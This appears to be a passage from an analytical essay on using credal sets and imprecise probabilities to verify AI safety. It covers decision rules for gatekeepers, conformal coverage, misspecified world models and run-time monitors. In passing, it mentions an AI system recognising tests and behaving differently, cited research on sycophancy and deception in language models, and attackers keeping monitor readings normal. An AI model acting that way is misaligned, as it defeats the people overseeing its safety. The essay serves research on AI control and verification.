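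The agent also played a version of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has already guessed whether the agent will take one box or two. A transparent box holds 1 dollar, and an opaque box holds 10 dollars if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box. Taking one box is best if the predictor's accuracy is above 55%, and the agent consistently found the best policy. But it knew the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn and no Knightian uncertainty to be cautious about. It succeeded because it evaluated whole policies, taking into account how the predictor responds to each one.

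None of these problems has states, so the agent's choices never change the situation it faces next. The number of outcomes is finite and the sets of hypotheses are small. These experiments can't show whether an agent could still do anything useful with a set of hypotheses wide enough to describe a city or a power grid.

### Other ways to choose with a set

Maximin is only one of many decision rules for credal sets, so paralysis might be a fault of the rule. To compare the alternatives, suppose that the gatekeeper has a third option besides passing and blocking the action. It can allow a half-size version, which has half the benefit and half the risk but costs an extra 0.0001 to arrange. The expected values under its two models are:

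| Option | Value under M1 | Value under M2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0.0009 | −0.019 | 0.019 |
| Half-size version | 0.00035 | −0.0096 | 0.0096 |
| Block | 0 | 0 | 0.0009 |

Maximin blocks the action, since the other two options have negative worst cases. Minimax regret chooses the option with the smallest value in the last column, so it also blocks.

Maximality removes an option only if some other option has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set. Here it removes nothing. The half-size version stays because it beats blocking under M1 and passing under M2. E-admissibility keeps only the options that are best under at least one distribution. It removes the half-size version, because passing is best when the weight on M2 is below about 4.5% and blocking is best above that.

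The Hurwicz rule scores each option by a weighted mix of its best and worst expected values. It allows the action if the weight on the worst case is less than about 4.5%. With only two models, this weight is equivalent to a probability for M2.

Rules that return several options avoid paralysis by leaving the decision to someone else. Nakharutai, Destercke and Troffaes (2024), in *Regret-Based Budgeted Decision Rules Under Severe Uncertainty*, point out that maximality can return every option, and in their worked example it keeps four out of five. They propose rules that limit the shortlist to a size chosen in advance. One rule chooses the shortlist that minimises the worst regret someone could face after choosing from it, if an opponent could then pick any option left off it. For a shortlist of one, the rule selects the fourth option, with a worst regret of 3. For a shortlist of two, it selects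 the first and second options, which reduce the worst regret to 1.4, so the best single option is not in the best pair. Such a shortlist could help people who review a few large decisions, but a gatekeeper that checks thousands of actions an hour needs a definite answer for each.

Minimax regret gives a definite answer and is often less strict than maximin. When the only choices are to pass or block, it passes an action if the midpoint between the lower and upper probabilities of harm is below the limit. If the harm probability under M2 were 0.0015 instead of 0.02, the midpoint would be 0.0008 and the action would pass, even though 0.0015 is above the limit of 0.001.

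The action passes only because M1 is in the set, which makes the rule unsuitable for a safety bound. The Hurwicz rule has the same weakness, because adding a model in which the action is harmless can improve the best case without affecting the worst. Among the rules that give a definite answer here, only maximin keeps the protection that makes it safe to add models.

### A limit instead of a ranking

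A verifier only has to check whether a policy's upper probability of harm is within the limit. It doesn't have to rank policies. Designers can choose among the policies that pass by any method they like, including expected benefit under their best single distribution, so worst-case reasoning applies only to the harm check.

This arrangement removes some of the drawbacks seen in the experiments. In the bandit with changing probabilities, neither arm harms anyone, so a verifier would allow both and leave an ordinary learner to find the better one. In the trap bandit, suppose the probability of the large loss were 0.0005 per pull. A maximin agent would still avoid the better-paying arm, because that arm's worst expected payoff would be 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, against 0.3 for the other arm. A verifier that limits the probability of the large loss to 0.001 per pull would allow the better-paying arm.

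At the actual loss probability of about 1%, the verifier would also forbid the higher-reward arm, and users in a safe world would lose the same 0.4 per pull. A limit reduces reward only by excluding policies that are too dangerous under some model in the set. If the set is so wide that this excludes every policy, replacing a ranking with a limit makes no difference.

### What happens after a refusal

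The gatekeeper example gave blocking a value of 0, which assumes that a refusal harms nobody. Suppose instead that an AI controller runs a hospital ventilator, and that a refusal hands the patient over to a simpler backup controller. The two models give these probabilities of harm:

| Controller | Harm under M1 | Harm under M2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.0001 | 0.02 |
| Backup | 0.005 | 0.03 |

The AI controller fails the limit of 0.001 because of M2. A verifier that tests only the AI controller will therefore switch to the backup, which is more dangerous under both models. The two ranges overlap, so comparing them doesn't reveal the mistake. The verifier has to compare the controllers within each model, as maximality does. The AI controller's probability of harm is lower by 0.0049 under M1 and by 0.01 under M2, so it is lower under every mixture of the two.

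A specification that counts only harm beyond what doing nothing would cause does not solve this problem, because doing nothing always passes, even when it would let a patient die. Such a specification can help stop an AI system from making things worse, but someone has to check separately that inaction is acceptable.

In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, Dalrymple wrote that if one of the plan's main assumptions proved false, people would find out before deployment, and the result would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe". This is true of harm from the AI system itself, but the plan was meant to end a period of acute risk, which implies that the world without the system is dangerous too. The plan partly allows for this by giving the people who decide on deployment two reports, one on the policy and one on where the world is heading without it.

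Once a system is running, it has to do something specific after a refusal. Kolly and Segerie describe a high-level policy that operates for perhaps a week at a time and trains narrower agents that operate for perhaps a minute. The narrower agents' reward becomes negative unless they stop in time and move smoothly into a shutdown state. People can also delete the high-level policy and start again, but Kolly and Segerie intend this for malfunctions, not for a system with the wrong goals.

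An agent can't safely stop halfway through a surgical operation just because its minute is up. The shutdown state therefore needs its own proof, like the backup policy in Dalrymple's thesis, covering every situation where the agent might have to stop. The designers should have that proof before the main policy starts, since there may be no safe option left by the time the verifier blocks the main policy from continuing. If the proofs for the backup and the main policy use the same set of models, an error in that set can invalidate both.

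## Whether the set contains the truth

If the true distribution lies outside the verifier's set of models, a correct proof can certify a dangerous system. Let K be the set, U(harm) the highest probability of harm over K, and P* the true distribution. The verifier proves that

if P* is in K, then P*(harm) ≤ U(harm)

but it can't prove that P* is in K. A proof about a single distribution has the same gap, and so does the Bayesian guardrail of Bengio and colleagues, which needs the true theory to have a positive prior weight. The central dispute about credal sets is whether they make this gap smaller or only move it.

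### How a small miss adds up

The bound doesn't fail as soon as P* leaves the set. It still holds if P* is no more dangerous than the worst member of K, and a near miss does limited damage. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event:

d(p, q) = max |p(A) − q(A)|, over all events A

If P* is within ε of some member p of K, then

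P*(harm) ≤ p(harm) + ε ≤ U(harm) + ε

With an upper bound of 0.0005 and a limit of 0.001, the system still meets the limit if ε is at most 0.0005.

However, ε measures the error over a complete course of events, so errors at each step accumulate. Suppose that, whatever has happened so far, the model's probabilities for the next step are within 0.0001 of the true ones. One can then pair a run of the model with a run of the real system so that the two diverge with probability at most 0.0001 at each step. By the per-step formula of Dalrymple and colleagues, the probability that they diverge within 1,000 steps is at most about 0.1, which is a hundred times the limit of 0.001. To keep ε to a tenth of the limit, the designers would need a per-step error of at most one in ten million.

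This calculation assumes that every error leads to harm. A model that is wrong about the colours of passing cars can be far from the truth in total variation and still give the right probability of a crash. Designers could tighten the bound by proving that some errors are harmless, or that the system recovers from small disturbances, but such a proof would also be about a model, which could itself be wrong.

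### Sets built from data

The simplest way to build a set is to run tests and count failures. If each of 3,000 independent trials fails with the same unknown probability p, the probability of no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 0.001. Engineers who see no failures can use the set of all values from 0 to 0.001. This is a 95% confidence interval because the procedure has at least 95% coverage, which means that it produces an interval containing the true p at least 95% of the time, whatever p is.

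Martin (2026), in *Statistics, imprecise probabilities, and possibilistic inferential models*, argues that reliable inference requires imprecise probabilities. The argument rests on the false confidence theorem, which applies to any method that turns data into a single distribution over an unknown. For every such method, there are false hypotheses to which it will often give a high probability.

Suppose, for example, that two satellites will collide if the gap between their paths is less than 20 metres in either direction, and that tracking errors have a standard deviation of one kilometre. A Bayesian with a flat prior gets a bell curve for the gap, and the 40-metre collision zone never receives more than about 1.6% of the probability, even if the satellites are on a direct collision course. Worse tracking lowers this figure. A 95% confidence interval, nearly four kilometres wide, would include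 a gap of zero 95% of the time when the satellites are heading straight for each other, so a verifier using it usually couldn't rule out the collision. It also couldn't rule out a collision for many satellites that will pass safely.

The theorem is a good reason to distrust a reassuring probability based on poor data, but it doesn't show that an interval will contain the truth when the statistical model is wrong. Martin assumes that the data are independent draws from one of the model's distributions and describes choosing the model as "extremely difficult".

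Coverage of 95% also leaves 5% of cases without a guarantee. If nothing limits the harm in those cases, the overall probability of harm could be as high as 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 0.051. Counting failures keeps this probability lower, because a high failure rate would usually show up in the trials. If the failure rate is p and engineers deploy a system only after 3,000 trials without a failure, the probability that they deploy it and the next use fails is p(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which never exceeds about 0.00012. Other ways of building sets may lack this protection.

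Conformal prediction is a method for getting coverage from complicated machine-learning models. Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier, in *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors*, use it to build credal sets for classification:

1. They train a model to predict a probability distribution over labels for each input.
2. They take separate calibration examples with known label distributions, and measure how far each prediction is from the known distribution.
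3. They choose a cut-off distance. For 90% coverage with 99 calibration examples, it is the 90th smallest distance.
4. For a new input, the credal set contains every distribution within the cut-off distance of the prediction.

The theorem requires the new example to be exchangeable with the calibration examples, meaning that every ordering of the 100 examples is equally likely. The new example's distance is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has at least a 90% chance of falling within the cut-off. This guarantee holds even if the model predicts badly, although the sets will then be large. Javanmardi and colleagues tested the method on ChaosNLI, a collection of sentence pairs that people interpret in different ways. For three sample pairs, the sets for 80% coverage filled between 6% and 47% of the space of possible distributions, depending on the pair and the distance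 measure.

Caprio, Stutz and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth*, prove that one version of this method always produces closed, convex sets. They point out that some researchers assume the true distribution is in their credal set, which the coverage theorem makes unnecessary. But the theorem needs calibration examples with known label distributions. In practice, researchers estimate these from panels of human annotators, so the sets will cover the annotators' distribution even if a shared misconception makes it wrong.

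Javanmardi and colleagues can allow for limited noise in the labels by widening the cut-off, but this requires knowing a tolerance that the noise rarely exceeds. If the noise exceeds it at most 5% of the time, they get 90% coverage of the truth by calibrating for about 94.7% coverage and then adding the tolerance to the cut-off.

Conformal coverage is an average over inputs, which is a more serious problem for safety. A method with 95% coverage could be right about every ordinary input and wrong about the 5% that are dangerous. *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves that calibrating separately within each group of inputs gives coverage within each group. But 99.9% coverage for a rare group requires at least 999 calibration examples from it. With fewer, the method has to include every possible distribution.

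Another approach is to start from an estimated distribution and include every distribution within some radius r of it. If r is a total variation distance, the upper probability of harm is the estimated probability plus r, so a limit of 0.001 on that upper probability requires a very small radius. For ten possible outcomes, a standard bound gives a requirement of about 20 million independent observations to get within 0.0005 of the true distribution with 95% confidence. The number is so large because the set has to allow for errors about every event, not just harm.

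The choice of distance can matter more than the radius. Under relative entropy, another common choice, a distribution is infinitely far from the estimate if it gives any probability to an event that the estimate treats as impossible. So if the estimate consists of past frequencies and a disaster has never happened, every distribution in a relative-entropy ball gives the disaster zero probability, however large the ball is.

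### Sets built from models and judgement

Designers can also vary their assumptions. In *Credal Bayesian Deep Learning* (2023), Caprio, Dutta and colleagues start with several priors for a neural network's parameters and several likelihoods, which describe how the data arise. They train a Bayesian network for each pair of prior and likelihood, and use all mixtures of the resulting predictions. This method did better than an ordinary ensemble of Bayesian networks at predicting motion for autonomous driving and at modelling glucose and insulin for an artificial pancreas.

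These tests are evidence that the method represents uncertainty better than the ensemble did, but not that its sets contain the truth. The method assumes that an ideal precise model exists and that the designers don't know which it is. If none of their priors and likelihoods, nor any mixture of them, describes the problem correctly, the whole set may be wrong. The algorithm also approximates each network's posterior distribution, so the edges of the set are approximate.

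When data are scarce, designers may ask experts for a range. If five experts each give one, the designers can keep the values that all five accept, but this set contains the truth only if every expert's range does. Keeping every value that at least one expert accepts is safer. If each expert has a 20% chance of missing the truth, and their errors are independent, the probability that all five miss it is 0.2⁵, or about 0.0003. If they all learned from the same mistaken textbook, the probability could still be 20%.

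Over-approximating physics relies least on past data about the particular system. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the best current theories are probably completely accurate in certain domains, since effects such as quantum gravity seem irrelevant to today's AI systems. The specification must then require the system to stay within those domains. Designers also need to measure the starting conditions or allow wide ranges for them.

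### When conditions change

A car company's 3,000 test drives without a failure are less informative if other drivers change their behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people may drive more aggressively around autonomous vehicles once they are used to them. If this raises the failure probability from 0.0005 to 0.002, the interval from 0 to 0.001 no longer contains it, even though nobody made a mistake in testing. They also point out that powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations, so designers should assume that conditions will shift.

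No method guarantees coverage under an arbitrary distribution shift, but for conformal methods the loss is bounded. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) proves that their coverage falls by at most the total variation distance between the old and new distributions. If that distance is 0.1, a method with 95% coverage still has at least 85%. Estimating the distance is impractical without knowing both distributions' densities, so the paper develops other bounds that need only unlabelled data from the new conditions.

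Giving recent examples more weight can help with gradual change. According to a theorem in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022), the loss of coverage is at most

the sum, over all calibration examples i, of wᵢ × dᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of example i, and dᵢ measures how much swapping that example with the new one changes the distribution of the model's errors. Suppose there is one example per day and dᵢ grows by 0.0001 per day of age. Equally weighting the last 1,000 days limits the loss to about 0.05. Equally weighting only the last 100 days lowers that limit to about 0.005, but with 100 examples, coverage above about 99% requires including every distribution.

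An adversary is harder to allow for, because the change depends on the method. *Strategic Conformal Prediction* deals with people who alter their own data in response to a model, as a loan applicant might open an extra bank account. One of its results concerns alterations that settle down over time. Calibration can catch up with these, but not with an attacker who finds a new attack after each recalibration. The AI system might also recognise a test and behave differently in it, in which case 3,000 clean tests are little evidence of what it will do afterwards.

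| Way of building the set | What has to be true | If conditions shift | If an adversary adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting failures | Trials are independent and the failure rate is fixed | Can fail | Can fail |
| Conformal credal set | New cases are exchangeable with calibration cases | Coverage falls by at most the total variation distance | Can fail unless the response settles |
| Ball around an estimate | The truth is within the radius | Holds for shifts within the radius | Holds for changes within the radius |
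| Credal Bayesian deep learning | The listed priors and likelihoods cover the truth | Holds only if they cover the new conditions | Holds only if they cover the response |
| Expert range | The range contains the true value | Holds if the experts allowed for the shift | Holds if the experts allowed for the response |
| Over-approximated physics | The laws apply and the starting conditions are right | Holds within the theory's domain | Holds for attacks that the model includes |

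Sets that already make room for change do best here, but their designers have to decide how much room is enough.

### From an arbitrary prior to an arbitrary edge

*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, makes this complaint about guaranteed safe AI as a whole. The speaker, who maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing library used by about a million developers, is not against formal verification. But the speaker objects that with a world model, a specification and a verifier, "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the model matches the world. The speaker would rather spend that effort listing specific threats and asking why each one would or wouldn't be a problem.

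The gatekeeper with models M1 and M2 shows how this objection applies to credal sets. Suppose its designers exclude all mixtures that give M2 a weight above w. The upper probability of harm is then

0.0001 + 0.0199w

With w = 4% this is about 0.0009, and the action passes. With w = 5% it is about 0.0011, and the action fails. The result changes at about 4.5%, the same point as for the gatekeeper that used a single weighted average. For this action, a set with a cap of 5% gives the same result as a single prior of 5%, so using a set has replaced an arbitrary prior with an arbitrary cap.

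The two methods differ more when the gatekeeper has to judge many actions. Another action might be more dangerous under M1 than under M2, in which case no single weight gives the worst case for both actions. A set gives the worst case for each, so a single pessimistic prior can't replace it. But evidence too weak to justify a weight of 1% instead of 5% will rarely justify a cap of 4% instead of 5%.

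The reader who raised the stroke example in discussion of infra-Bayesianism also questioned falling back on the worst case when no average can be trusted. If the truth may lie outside the hypotheses being considered, the reader wrote, "you don't have the worst case either". The M3 example shows that this is correct. The reader agreed that sets simplify the problem, but not that they remove it. A set wide enough to guarantee that it includes M3 would block almost everything.

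### Errors that every member shares

A set of models protects against an error only if some of the models don't contain it. Suppose a delivery robot's accident rate is 0.0001 per trip at low speed and 0.01 at high speed, but every model in the set assumes a single rate for all speeds, with the models' rates ranging from 0.0001 to 0.01. A planner using this set finds no safety benefit in slowing down, so it sends the robot out at full speed. The results fit the model with a rate of 0.01, so they don't reveal the error. Under that model, slow trips would be just as dangerous, so the planner never tries them.

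In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) study agents whose actions produce data that reinforce a flawed model. They call a class of models misspecified if the true process lies outside it and no sequence of members comes arbitrarily close. An agent with such a class learns whichever members best fit the data from its own behaviour, then chooses the best action under those members. It can settle into a bad habit or cycle endlessly. Xu and colleagues use this framework to explain sycophancy and deception in language models, and report behaviour that matches its predictions in six model families.

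Their work is about an agent's beliefs, but a verifier faces the same danger if it refines its set using data from the policy it has approved. They propose designing the agent's beliefs so that no belief it can hold would justify an unsafe action. This may work for known failures, but someone must still decide which beliefs to allow, which again means choosing the boundary of a set.

A wrong definition of harm affects every member of the set too. If the specification counts only collisions, the verifier can calculate their worst-case probability correctly under every model and still approve a robot that parks across wheelchair ramps. Adding models of traffic won't help, because the verifier would still calculate only the probability of collisions under each one.

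A false assumption of independence can cause a larger error than a range that is too narrow. Suppose a camera and a laser sensor each miss a pedestrian with a probability between 0.001 and 0.003. If every model in the set assumes independence, the worst-case probability that both miss is 0.000009. If fog blinds both at once, that probability could be 0.003, more than 300 times as high. Even raising the top of both ranges to 0.01 increases the calculated bound only to 0.0001.

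The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) divides the operation of a world model into six stages, from collecting observations, through predicting what will happen and choosing actions, to updating the model. Such an error can arise at any stage, lead to unsafe decisions and persist through later updates, so accurate predictions alone don't establish safety. A credal set over transition probabilities covers only the predictions of what happens next. Designers can add sets for other problems, such as sensor errors or faulty motors, but only for problems they anticipate.

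### How much of the world a proof can cover

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay by Andrew Dickson, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. One of its examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool called PropCheck to rule out internal faults in the landing software, but their proof didn't cover the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

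Dickson doubts that researchers will soon be able to model the rest. To predict precisely how a new virus would affect people, they would have to simulate a body of some 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Dickson also points out that someone with a valid proof about a DNA synthesiser can't easily tell whether the machine in front of them matches the one in the proof. It might contain a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door, in which case no model in the set would describe it accurately.

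A commenter replied that the proposals involve narrower claims, such as that a synthesiser can't produce certain known pathogens. This seems to be a fair answer to the demand for a simulated body. Sets weaken that demand further, because an upper bound doesn't require a precise prediction. But a list of known pathogens omits new ones, so the narrower claim is easier to prove partly because it rules out less harm. With either claim, the machine may still not match the proof.

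Other assessments are less hostile but agree that the model is the weak point. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis that uses formal methods, warns that its guarantees hold in an ideal model and apply to reality only as far as the model describes it well. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research direction but acknowledges that they "remain challenging to construct".

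### Why membership is easier to defend than exact truth

A valve's probability of jamming is almost certainly not exactly 0.0137, but it may well lie between 0.01 and 0.02. Inexact models can also be very useful, as they have been in engineering. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory eventually cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. Engineers didn't need an exact model of each bridge, because they could leave a margin for error. However, they had many collapses to learn from, and wind, unlike an attacker, isn't directed at a bridge's weakest point.

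The claim that the set contains the truth becomes harder to defend as a model grows, because all the model's ranges have to be right at once. If a model contains 1,000 independent ranges, each with 95% coverage, the probability that all of them contain the truth may be as low as 0.95¹⁰⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. Designers can get 95% coverage for the whole model by requiring 99.995% for each range, even if the errors are dependent. For components they can test, this takes moderately more testing. Showing that a failure rate is at most 0.001, for example, takes about 9,900 trials without a failure instead of 3,000. Events that nobody can repeat, such as the first deployment of a new kind of AI system, can't be tested this way.

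An infra-Bayesian partial hypothesis needs fewer ranges, so it is more likely to be true. But its designers still have to know which features determine harm, so it doesn't protect against leaving out a variable that matters.

Infradistributions can also soften the sharp edge, much as the inconsistency scores in Dalrymple's revised thesis do. If c(q) is the penalty for a distribution q, zero inside the set and rising outside it, the verifier calculates

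B = max [q(harm) − c(q)], over all distributions q

and the true probability of harm is then at most B + c(P*). If the penalty is the total variation distance from K, B equals U(harm), and this is the same bound as for a near miss. Other penalties can treat some errors as less serious than others. This avoids a sudden loss of all guarantees at the edge, but the designers now have to justify the penalties, and they still don't know c(P*).

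Auditors can check some edges more easily than they can check a prior. Maintenance records can refute the claim that a valve jams at most once in 100 uses, but it is hard to say what would refute a prior weight of 1% on M2. Designers can also report the weight on M2 at which the gatekeeper's verdict changes. If that weight were 4.5%, a regulator would only have to decide whether M2 could reasonably deserve more. With thousands of ranges there is no single threshold, though a verifier could identify the ranges with the least room for error. None of this would help an auditor find M3, because nobody has written it down.

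### Detecting departures from the set

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that an autonomous car should carry run-time monitors, which check during operation whether the world model's assumptions still hold. If they don't, the car should switch to a backup before the situation becomes dangerous. Such a monitor only has to detect when the observations no longer fit any member of the set, so it can work without the true distribution being known.

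Suppose every model in the set puts the probability of an emergency stop at 0.001 or less in each hour of driving. The monitor keeps a score that starts at 1. It multiplies the score by 10 after an hour with an emergency stop and by about 0.991 after an hour without one. If the probability is 0.001 or less, the expected score never rises, so the score has at most a 1% chance of reaching 100, however long the car operates. If the probability has risen to 0.01, the score will typically reach 100 after roughly 330 hours and three or four emergency stops. The monitor can then report that the set probably no longer contains the truth.

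This works because emergency stops are common enough to count and usually do no harm. If the monitor had to count fatal crashes, it would raise the alarm too late. The monitor is also slow to detect small errors. A similar monitor would need about 120,000 steps to detect that the probability of an event had risen from 0.0001 to 0.0002 per step, yet an error of that size can add 0.1 to the probability of harm over 1,000 steps. A fleet of 1,000 cars could gather the same evidence in about 120 steps per car if every car faces the same change.

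Monitoring can expose some errors that all members of the set share. If the camera and the laser sensor fail together on an empty road, that one event is strong evidence against independence, and nobody gets hurt. But the robot that always travels at full speed would need to make some slow trips before monitoring could reveal that speed matters. A monitor that checks only for collisions would never detect that the definition of harm is too narrow. And an attacker who knows what the monitor measures can try to keep those measurements normal until it is too late for the backup to help.
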